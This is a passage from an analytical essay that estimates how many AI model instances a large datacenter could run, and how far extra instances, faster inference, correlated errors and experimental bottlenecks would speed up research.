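But the bottom row probably understates what a site can do with long contexts. Epoch treats every request as new, so the chips read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, and reading takes up most of their time. An agent (an instance that works through a task in many steps) writes a little, runs a program, reads the result and writes some more. Its context keeps growing, but the chips have already processed most of it.

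The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis tests this with AgentX, a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, in which most of each request comes from the cache. But SemiAnalysis explains that the caches of long conversations can fill the chips' fast memory, so the operator has to move some of them to slower storage and send each new request to the chips that hold its history. A site full of research agents would probably fall somewhere between the lower two rows.

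Another benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, counts how many coding agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for speed and response time. Blockchain News reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, which would be 23 million on 400,000 chips. If the datacenter generated 690 million tokens per second, as in the middle row, each agent would get about 30 tokens per second, so the two methods roughly agree.

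Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) gives the result for GB300 racks as 61,354 agents per megawatt. Multiplying this by a thousand would overstate how many agents a gigawatt datacenter can run. At 57.5 agents per chip, 61,354 agents would need 1,067 chips, which leaves less than 1 kilowatt per chip, under half of what Abilene uses.

### Larger models and longer tasks

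Kimi K2.6 is not a genius. It scores about as well on Epoch's index as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 8 points below GPT-5.5 from April 2026. Epoch guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. For GPT-5, Epoch AI estimates between 50 and 300 billion active weights, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. A model with ten times the active weights needs about ten times the arithmetic per token, so the site could run as few as a tenth of the workers. (The loss is smaller at long contexts, where much of the work is comparing tokens with each other.)

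Using more tokens per task has the same effect. If the model had ten times the active weights and each workday took ten times as many tokens, the bottom row would fall to between 6,000 and 60,000 workers, each costing between $110,000 and $1.1 million a year. That workforce would still be comparable in size to the staff of all the frontier AI companies, but far smaller than the population of most countries.

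The conversion from tokens to work may be too generous. Epoch cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and estimates that this included about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday, each employee would have had between an eighth of a digital worker and slightly more than one. Meta probably did not get anything close to the work of 85,000 extra people from this. METR's tasks are well defined and easy to score, whereas employees also use tokens on false starts, work that nobody ends up using, and questions that a colleague could have answered quickly.

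The figures will also improve over time. Epoch finds that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, and that developers keep matching the performance of older large models with smaller ones. But by the time a site can run a million instances of today's best model, the best model will probably be larger.

### Other ways to reach a number

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers. It started with OpenAI's hardware, which it put at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference, enough for about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day after allowing for idle time. GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so this hardware could generate somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch estimated that ChatGPT was sending 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each,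 plus a quarter more for other software that uses the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two approaches into a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. If people think at about 380 words per minute, they think 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and OpenAI could have run 80 million digital workers. With the METR figures, it could have run between 2.4 and 24 million. The published figure of 7 million combines the two methods. The METR conversion deserves more weight because it measures completed tasks, while the other assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as the same amount of human thought.

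Before forecasters could count the tokens a language model produces, they usually divided a computer's operations per second by a brain's. The standard source for the brain's figure is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that grew partly out of arguments by Amodei, who was advising the foundation at the time.

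Carlsmith's main method estimates how many operations per second it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He finds answers from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed below 10%. He consulted more than 30 experts but stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

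At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain would use 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so OpenAI's 10<sup>25</sup> would be enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only about 60. A simulated brain that never slept would also do three eight-hour workdays every day, which reduces the gap to about 20 times.

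Abilene's chips could perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second at full speed, so the same division gives 1 million brains. Carlsmith's plausible range gives anywhere from 10,000 to 100 million. At 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s per brain, the entire site would match one person. This range is too wide to be much of a check on the token-based estimates. Carlsmith also assumes that a computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, but these are often the bottleneck when a site serves a language model.

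The two methods give different results because GPT-5, at 380 words per minute, would use only about 1 to 5 trillion operations per second, at least 200 times fewer than the 10<sup>15</sup> that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a brain. Either language models need much less computation than brains do for the same thinking, or a token of their output contains much less thought than the equivalent words in a person's head. The METR results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right, since GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as Epoch's estimate for a person thinking for the same period.

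As a further check, we can estimate a cluster's output from the number of training tokens, without estimating the brain's computation or the model's size. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, because processing each token takes 2N and calculating the gradients takes roughly another 4N. Writing a token takes 2N. A cluster that has just trained a model on D tokens could therefore write about 3D tokens in the same length of time, if it used its chips equally well.

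For example, if training took 100 days and D was 30 trillion tokens, the cluster could generate 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 0.9 trillion a day. That is enough for 110,000 to 1.1 million digital workers.

This check gives lower numbers than the table because it assumes a model that took the whole cluster 100 days to train, which would be far larger than Kimi K2.6. It is still somewhat optimistic, because chips spend more of their time waiting for memory when generating text than when training a model.

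*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, makes a cruder estimate. It assumes that a server with eight older chips can support 15 workers who each write 100 tokens per second. At that rate, 400,000 chips would support 750,000 workers, which is near the bottom of the range for long contexts.

The most detailed forecast of a research workforce comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically in 2027. In its *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to run 300,000 copies of its AI at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. His summary rounds the year-end forecast up to a million copies at 50 times human speed. The copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power, since Dean expects it to reserve about a third for the experiments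 they design.

That 6% is equivalent to about a million H100s, so Dean's entire workforce would fit into a site the size of Abilene. That workforce would write 258 million tokens per second, which is between the figures in the lower two rows of the table. But Dean's model is much larger than Kimi K2.6, with 2 trillion weights, all active. He makes up for this with a custom chip that he expects the company to design with AI's help in 2027. His figures for the number of copies are therefore part of the scenario and don't independently support it.

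### Speed against number

Human thought at 380 words per minute is equivalent to about 8.4 tokens per second. In Epoch's calculation, each user gets at least 35 tokens per second, which is about 4 times human pace and roughly the speed of several leading models in May 2026. An instance needs 84 tokens per second to write at 10 times human pace, and 844 to write at 100 times.

An instance can write faster than a person thinks and still take longer to do the same work. If a workday's worth of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, an instance that writes 35 tokens per second needs between 6 and 63 hours to do it. At this speed a digital worker might be anywhere from slightly faster than a person to eight times slower, and the datacenter's advantage comes entirely from running many workers at once. Doing the work in a tenth of a workday would take between 280 and 2,800 tokens per second, and doing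 it in a hundredth would take at least 2,800 and possibly 28,000. The instance also has to wait for any programs it runs, and they don't run faster when it writes faster.

An operator can speed up an instance by spreading the model over more chips, so that each has fewer weights to fetch. But the chips then have to exchange partial results about four times in each of the model's layers, and the exchanges take longer as more chips join in. In a simple version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B on n H100s takes

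0.64 × (√n − 1) + 21.2 / n milliseconds per token.

One chip takes 21.2 milliseconds per token. Sixteen chips take 3.2 milliseconds, which is about 300 tokens per second, but sixty-four take 4.8, so adding the extra chips makes the model slower. Erdil's full calculation includes further delays and gives top speeds on H100s of between 106 and 215 tokens per second for the five models he tested, even with speculative decoding and no regard for cost. The fastest arrangement for GPT-4 uses 460 chips to serve a single user at 106 tokens per second, about 13 times human pace.

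Newer chips improve volume more than speed. Erdil found that each new generation of Nvidia's chips increased the speed available at a fixed cost per token by only about 25%. One reason, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, is that memory bandwidth improves by a factor of two to three with each generation, but the delay before the first byte arrives hasn't improved.

Dean compares the extremes of the trade between speed and number of instances, using a thousand of his imagined 2027 chips and a model with 10 trillion weights. If each chip runs its own copy of the weights and fills the rest of its memory with contexts averaging 20,000 tokens, the thousand chips can serve 440,000 instances at 45 tokens per second. If the chips instead work in groups of ten, with ten instances per group, they can serve 1,000 instances at 1,350 tokens per second. Each instance is 30 times faster, but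 there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by a factor of 15. Few operators would choose either extreme. Speeding up each instance reduces total output only a little at first, but much more near the maximum speed.

The fastest service for a leading model in 2026 runs on a different kind of chip, a Cerebras processor that is the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model's weights in memory on the wafer itself. Cerebras announced in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) that its hardware was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second for a select group of customers. That is about 90 times human pace in text. An instance at this speed would get through a workday's tokens in between 18 minutes and 3 hours. In September, Cerebras and its partner Gimlet Labs set a target of 3,000 tokens per second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras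 Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*.

Wafers have little memory for their price. Dean lists Cerebras's current wafer at 44 gigabytes and $2 to 3 million, compared with 192 gigabytes and $50,000 for an Nvidia B200, though the wafer's bandwidth is more than 2,000 times greater. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need 12 wafers, which would cost $24 to 36 million and leave 28 gigabytes free. By Epoch's figures, that is enough for the caches of about 100 users with 8,000 tokens of context each, or 6 users with 128,000. Operators can ease this limit by keeping caches elsewhere, but wafers still suit a small number of urgent jobs better than a workforce of millions.

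Better software is also making ordinary chips faster. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a program called TileRT ran a 744-billion-weight model at 500 tokens per second per user on a single server of B200s, about three times the speed of a GB300 rack with conventional software. At the same cost per token, the speed gain was at most a factor of two.

NVIDIA claims that its next system, Vera Rubin, can deliver up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens per second. NVIDIA made the measurement itself, and the chosen speed may exaggerate the new system's advantage if the old one is close to its limit at that speed. Even so, the result suggests that running models at around 20 times human pace will soon take much less energy.

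Amodei's definition requires millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million instances at 10 times human speed would write 170 million tokens per second. A site like Abilene could produce that with a model like Kimi K2.6 and medium contexts. Five million instances at 100 times human speed would write 4.2 billion tokens per second, nearly twice what Abilene could produce even with short contexts and slow service. Meta's Hyperion, with 3.6 times Abilene's computing power, would have enough raw capacity for that by 2028, but the GPUs that Epoch modelled could not reach the required speed. If Amodei's speeds refer to work done rather than text written, even two million instances at 10 times human speed would need at least 560 million tokens per second. That would use most of Abilene's output at medium context, without counting the capacity lost by serving each instance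 eight times faster than Epoch assumes.

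## How much more research comes from more minds

Five million digital workers would be about 500 times the staff of the frontier AI companies. They would probably not make discoveries 500 times as fast, even if each was as good as a human researcher, because some would repeat each other's work and the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Economists have a standard formula for both effects and many decades of data on human research, but those data are a limited guide to research by copies of a model.

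### The research production function

The formula comes from the economist Charles Jones. Earlier models had implied that a country with more researchers would keep growing faster, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicted this. In a later survey, *Growth and Ideas*, Jones writes the relationship in a form equivalent to this:

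new ideas per year = ν × S<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>φ</sup>

S is the number of researchers (adjusted for skill), A is the stock of existing ideas, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the parallelisation penalty, the loss from having more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. At 0.5, for example, it takes four times as many researchers to double the flow.

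The other exponent, φ (phi), measures the net effect of past discoveries on new ones. Old ideas can help, as calculus helped physicists, which alone would make φ positive. Jones compares the opposite effect to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

Going from 10,000 researchers to 5 million, with the same stock of ideas, multiplies the flow by 500<sup>λ</sup>:

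| λ | Flow of ideas with twice the researchers | Flow with 500 times the researchers | Ideas per researcher after the 500-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 6 times | 1% of the former level |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 22 times | 4% |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 106 times | 21% |
| 1 | 2 times | 500 times | 100% |

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known measurements are by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as a field's rate of progress divided by its effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a college graduate, so laboratory equipment counts as well as people.

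In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues find that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in the economy's overall productivity has slowed a little. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, though that factor ranges from 8 to about 350 depending on whose spending they count. Research productivity fell by around 5% a year for crop yields, and fell at more than 85% of the companies they studied. There were a few exceptions, including one of their two measures for cotton.

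Dividing Jones's formula by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, which is proportional to S<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>, where β (beta) is 1 − φ. When β is larger, progress gets harder more quickly. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4 for the American economy but only 0.2 for chips. With a β of 3.4, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% of growth about 11 times as hard. With the chip estimate, the same doubling makes it only 15% harder. Research productivity in chips fell so much mainly because companies put so much more research into them.

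Other evidence gives a different size for this effect. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of φ and found an average slightly below 1, which would put β just above zero. Part of the difference may come from units, since patent counts and percentages of economic productivity measure different things. The economy-wide figure seems closer to what people mean by progress, but it could be too pessimistic for a young field.

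The value of β matters a great deal for how long a burst of extra research lasts. Suppose an economy's productivity is growing at 1.5% a year when its research effort jumps 500-fold and then stays constant. Growth speeds up immediately by 500<sup>λ</sup>, then slows as ideas get harder. After t years, the level of technology has risen by a factor of

(1 + βgt)<sup>1/β</sup>

where g is the growth rate just after the jump. The estimate of 3.4 for β assumes that λ is 1, and a lower λ needs a roughly proportionally lower β to fit the same history. With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, technology improves about fivefold in ten years, which would otherwise take 110 years. With λ at 0.3 and β at 1, it doubles, which would otherwise take 45. The initial flows of ideas in these two cases differ by a factor of 78, but the results after a decade differ by less than three. So for the economy as a whole, λ matters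 less over ten years than the table suggests. Both results also assume that laboratories and equipment grow 500-fold along with the researchers, which a datacenter full of software would not achieve.

A workforce that keeps growing would do much better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 and considers a decade in which AI research effort grows about fivefold a year. In that scenario, technology becomes around 50 times more advanced, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

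New chips could provide some of that growth, and research that lets AI run on less computing power could provide more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these efficiency gains as population growth, because the same hardware can then run more AI researchers. The process accelerates only if λη > β, where η measures how strongly new ideas raise efficiency. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, η has to exceed 2, so each doubling of the stock of ideas must more than quadruple the number of AI researchers. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough in this model either, because growth stops accelerating and may fade away unless the researchers also become more capable quickly enough.

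### Where the estimates of λ come from

Bloom and colleagues write that there is "no consensus" on λ. They assume 1 for simplicity and check their results with 0.75, which lengthens the economy's halving time from 13 years to 17. They note that the economist Michael Kremer considers values above 1, since researchers in a larger community can help each other. Pooled published estimates average only about 0.2.

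An average of 0.2 is hard to believe as a general rule. It would mean that 1,000 researchers achieve only as much as one researcher working four times as fast, and few laboratory directors would trade the thousand for the one. A value of 0.4, which makes the thousand equal to one person working at 16 times normal speed, is less obviously wrong for a narrow problem.

History doesn't settle the value of λ, because the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge rose together. If λ were 1, the 41-fold fall in American research productivity would all be due to ideas getting harder to find. If λ were near zero, nearly all of the 23-fold increase in effort would have been wasted on duplication, and ideas would have become less than twice as hard to find. Both values fit the same data, but they imply very different results when a company adds millions of workers at once.

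Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower over a short period than a long one. A country that tried to double its research in a year would have to hire less able people and put many of them on the same few topics. Over decades, students can train for new fields and the crowding eases. A datacenter could add its workers in weeks, so the short-run value is the relevant one, but some of the reasons it is lower apply only to people.

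One such reason is that the average talent of researchers can fall as their number grows. The share of Americans working in research has tripled since the 1960s. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that this growth lowered the average ability of researchers by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They infer ability from earnings. People who left research for other jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving, and presumably those most recently drawn in, were less able than average. They also cite Danish evidence that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after an expansion of places in 2002.

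Correcting for this raises Ekerdt and Wu's forecast of long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, which implies a β a little over half as large. Identical copies would not have this problem, since the five-millionth is as able as the first. (The figures from Bloom and colleagues already allow for some of it, because less able researchers earn less and so count for less.)

Human researchers also duplicate work because companies compete. Several firms may race for the same patent, and each hides its failures from the others. A single operator with five million instances has no reason to make them race or hide failures from each other, although two AI companies might still duplicate each other's work this way.

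### Copies that think alike

People duplicate work even though they have different teachers, tastes and life histories. Instances of one model have the same training, so they may duplicate much more.

In an early test, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several research topics. Only about 200 ideas per topic were distinct, so the model generated each one about 20 times on average. Expert reviewers still rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, though slightly less feasible. The study used one 2024 model and one set of prompts, so the numbers may be quite different for later models.

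*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed more broadly that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, it reported that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the answers did not collapse into two clusters. They also object to the baseline. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, and any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, but they find that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied. An operator could therefore reduce duplication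 by giving instances different instructions.

The evidence for shared errors is firmer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any link between the models. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so better models may be less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

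*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 test questions that all 37 of its models had answered wrongly. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. Some of the unanimous answers may reflect mistakes in the answer key, but that would hardly explain the whole pattern.

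Statisticians have a simple formula for what this does to a group's judgement. If N advisers each estimate the same quantity, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ (rho), the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred advisers are worth about nine independent ones, and five million are worth ten. With ρ at 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two. Instances of a single model could well have a higher correlation than the different models in these studies, though nobody needs five million opinions on one question. The formula does not apply to instances working on separate problems, but it does apply when they review each other's results, which is how science usually catches errors.

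### What an operator can do with copies

Copies of an AI also have advantages that no human organisation has. They don't leave to start a competitor, and any number can begin from the same saved state, so none has to spend months learning what a predecessor knew.

An operator can also divide the work much more precisely. It can assign each of a thousand instances a different approach to a proof, tell them not to try the others, and keep a shared record of every failed attempt. Human researchers rarely publish their failures, so others repeat them.

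A shared record becomes harder to use as the workforce grows. If five million instances each wrote a 1,000-token report every day, the daily total would be 5 billion tokens, 5,000 times what an instance with a million-token context can view at once. Some instances would have to do the work of managers, summarising reports and deciding who needs to know what. They would probably do this faster and more cheaply than human managers, but they would introduce some mistakes.

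The gain from adding workers also depends on how many problems they can work on. Five million workers would be fewer than the world's existing researchers, and if they were spread across all of science and engineering, they could take up questions nobody has had time for. If all five million worked on improving language models, they would run out of distinct things to do much sooner. λ should therefore be closer to 1 for a broad programme of research than for a narrow one.

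### More attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to use more copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success, and 500 give more than 99%.

On real problems, success rises more slowly with the number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model tried repeatedly to fix real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% with up to 250 attempts each. If every fault had been equally hard, 20 attempts would have been enough to fix 97%. But the model fixed some faults almost every time and others once in hundreds of tries or never. On most of the tasks in the paper, the share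 of problems solved rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points.

In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, but a correct attempt is useful only if someone can identify it. For software, a set of tests can do this automatically. Where no automatic check existed, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and having another model score the answers. Neither method improved much beyond a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers.

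*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found a similar gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

Checking has to be accurate as well as cheap. Suppose one attempt in a thousand at a hard problem is correct, and a test accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the test accepts 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten accepted answers are wrong. Making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. If an expert needs an hour to examine each accepted answer, the operator must pay for 1,099 hours of work, which will usually cost more than generating all the attempts.

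Many copies of a model are well suited to mathematics when a program can check every step of a proof, and to writing faster software, because a computer can test and time the result. A new economic theory or a proposed drug is much harder to check, and some checks have to wait for an experiment. In those fields, extra attempts help only as far as the model can narrow them down using its own judgement, which all the copies share.

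### Teams of agents

Agents can divide a job between them instead of making separate attempts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently; in the second, a central agent coordinated the rest; in the third, they communicated directly with each other; and the fourth combined central coordination with direct communication. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team and task on six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same so that only the organisation differed.

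The results depended heavily on the task. Compared with a single agent, teams did up to about 80% better on financial analysis, which splits into parts that agents can research separately. On a planning task, where each step depends on the one before, they did as much as 70% worse. Since the token budget was the same, teams had fewer tokens left for the task after using some to coordinate. More capable models scored higher on average under all five arrangements, so a better model helped more consistently than a bigger team.

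*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) instead varied the number of agents in teams that built applications. Its title refers to a book by Frederick Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose, so beyond eight, total token use grew faster than the team. But token use doesn't measure the quality of the software. A small application also may not contain enough separate work for more than eight agents, and a larger project, such as an operating system, might keep many more busy.

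Neither experiment comes near the scale of Amodei's claim. If a team of eight has trouble dividing the work on an application, a million instances won't work as one team, but they could work as 125,000 teams of eight on different projects. That would count as the research of a nation only if there were 125,000 projects worth doing and some way to judge the results.

### A few fast minds or many slow ones

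The parallelisation penalty applies to adding researchers, not to making each one faster. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast doesn't duplicate her own work, and she can use what she has just learned in her next idea. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that real insight is always serial in this way. Engineers can divide routine work such as tuning and testing, but according to this argument, extra instances don't help produce a new theory or design, while faster thinking does. At 100 times human speed, a year of human thinking would take less than four days.

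The argument is probably too strong. Several people often make the same discovery independently, and a larger community is more likely to include someone with the right background to make it. But speed is clearly an advantage whenever each step depends on the last.

That changes how an operator should use a datacenter. In Dean's example, a thousand chips could run either 440,000 slow instances or 1,000 that are each 30 times as fast. If research output is proportional to speed and to the number of instances raised to the power λ, the two arrangements produce the same amount of research when 440<sup>λ</sup> = 30, or λ is about 0.56. At a λ of 0.75, the slow instances produce about three times as much research as the fast ones. At 0.4, the fast instances produce more than twice as much as the slow ones, as long as the fast instances don't spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

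The penalty needn't stay the same, because better tools for dividing and combining work could reduce it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if AI has automated its own research but only a limited amount of that research can run in parallel. If the limit rises more slowly than the supply of AI researchers, progress may still accelerate, but less quickly. If the limit hardly rises at all, progress doesn't accelerate indefinitely, however many researchers the chips can run. Epoch AI notes that forecasters would therefore need to know how far research on parallelisation can raise the limit, as well as how fast algorithms improve.

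## What research needs besides thinking

Even a perfectly organised workforce of AI researchers would spend part of its time waiting for results. Amodei accepts this in *Machines of Loving Grace* and explains it with an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once every plane has a pilot, recruiting more pilots adds little. He suggests we similarly ask how much more intelligence helps with a given task, and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

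### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five things that could hold back a country of geniuses. Cells, animals and chemical reactions run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no amount of intelligence could make sense of them much better than people do now. Laws, habits and institutions slow progress. Finally, physical law forbids some things, such as travelling faster than light.

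Only the limits set by physical law are certain to be permanent, though those set by chaos are almost as certain. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a constant factor in each period. If they double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days, and a million times more precisely by about twenty.

The other limits are less strict than they seem. An experiment may take a fixed amount of time, but researchers might find a way to do without it. They can't make a mouse age faster, for example, but they might be able to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Missing data are a similar limit. Physicists can design a bigger accelerator, and better thinking might help them build it sooner, but they would still have to build it to get the data.

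Human institutions are the hardest to classify. No law of nature sets how long a drug trial must take, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many patients, so a drug that worked well could have a much smaller trial. But an AI that keeps to the law can't just change the rules, and public opposition may slow datacenter construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American datacenter projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

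Some readers think Amodei treats the limits as too firm. In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that anyone could be confident a bottleneck was unavoidable, since AI would put far more thought into the problem than civilisation has so far. Another suggested that humanlike robots could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold. Robots might pipette and load machines that much faster, but they wouldn't make cells divide faster.

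### The arithmetic of a fixed step

If a share s of a project's time can't be shortened, and the rest goes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If s is 20%, thinking 10 times faster makes the project 3.6 times as fast, and thinking 100 times faster makes it 4.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would make it 5 times as fast.

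The fixed share varies widely between fields. In mathematics it can be very small. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993, and he spent almost all of that time thinking. In AI research, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that training a system from scratch takes months. In biology, Amodei says that growing cells takes days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and studies of people often take years.

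The table applies the formula to four projects with durations of this kind, assuming that thinking becomes 100 times faster. The planning times for the AI model and the drug are only illustrative, as are the six months that human referees spend on the proof.

| Project | Thinking | Fixed steps | Total after the speed-up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard proof, checked by human referees | 84 months | 6 months | 6.8 months | 13 times |
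| A new AI model, trained from scratch | 6 months | 3 months | 3.1 months | 2.9 times |
| A possible drug, tested on cells and animals | 15 months | 9 months | 9.2 months | 2.6 times |
| The same drug, with a two-year human trial | 15 months | 33 months | 33.2 months | 1.4 times |

For the proof, only the referees limit the gain. If the AI writes the proof in a form that a program can check, the fixed time shrinks to hours and the gain approaches 100. The drug has no similar shortcut unless somebody finds a substitute for testing on animals and patients.

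Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speedup. Even if thinking were 100 times faster, the formula gives a tenfold speedup only when the fixed share is below about 9%. The fixed share in both drug projects is well above that.

His prediction can still be right, because the formula describes one project with a fixed list of steps. A field can run many projects at once, and better researchers can choose experiments that make others unnecessary. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that a shortage of skill limits how many are made. Some discoveries also came late. Biologists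 had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks most such discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many in parallel.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that biology was short of ideas in at least one important case. But discoveries that could have come earlier are easy to pick out in hindsight, and a fair count would also include those that had to wait for an instrument. Amodei himself is very sceptical that biology could advance 100 years in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

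### Experiments on the same chips

AI research doesn't have to wait for animal experiments, but most new ideas about training still need to be tested, usually by training a model. The computing power used for these tests is called experimental compute. The AI systems that plan the experiments run on the same kind of chips, so using more chips for planning leaves fewer for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a released model. If a site like Abilene kept 90% of its chips for experiments, it could run only 0.7 to 7.5 million digital workers with medium contexts, instead of 7 to 75 million.

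In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how large that share is at any AI company, so it could still be small.

A company could save chips by doing its experiments on small models. If a test that uses a thousandth of the computing power of a full training run is reliable, the company can do a thousand tests in place of one full run. But some improvements matter mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report a study by Gundlach and others in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for early training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 a year for small ones. A researcher who tested everything on small models might therefore reject some of the best ideas.

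### Can more thinking replace experiments?

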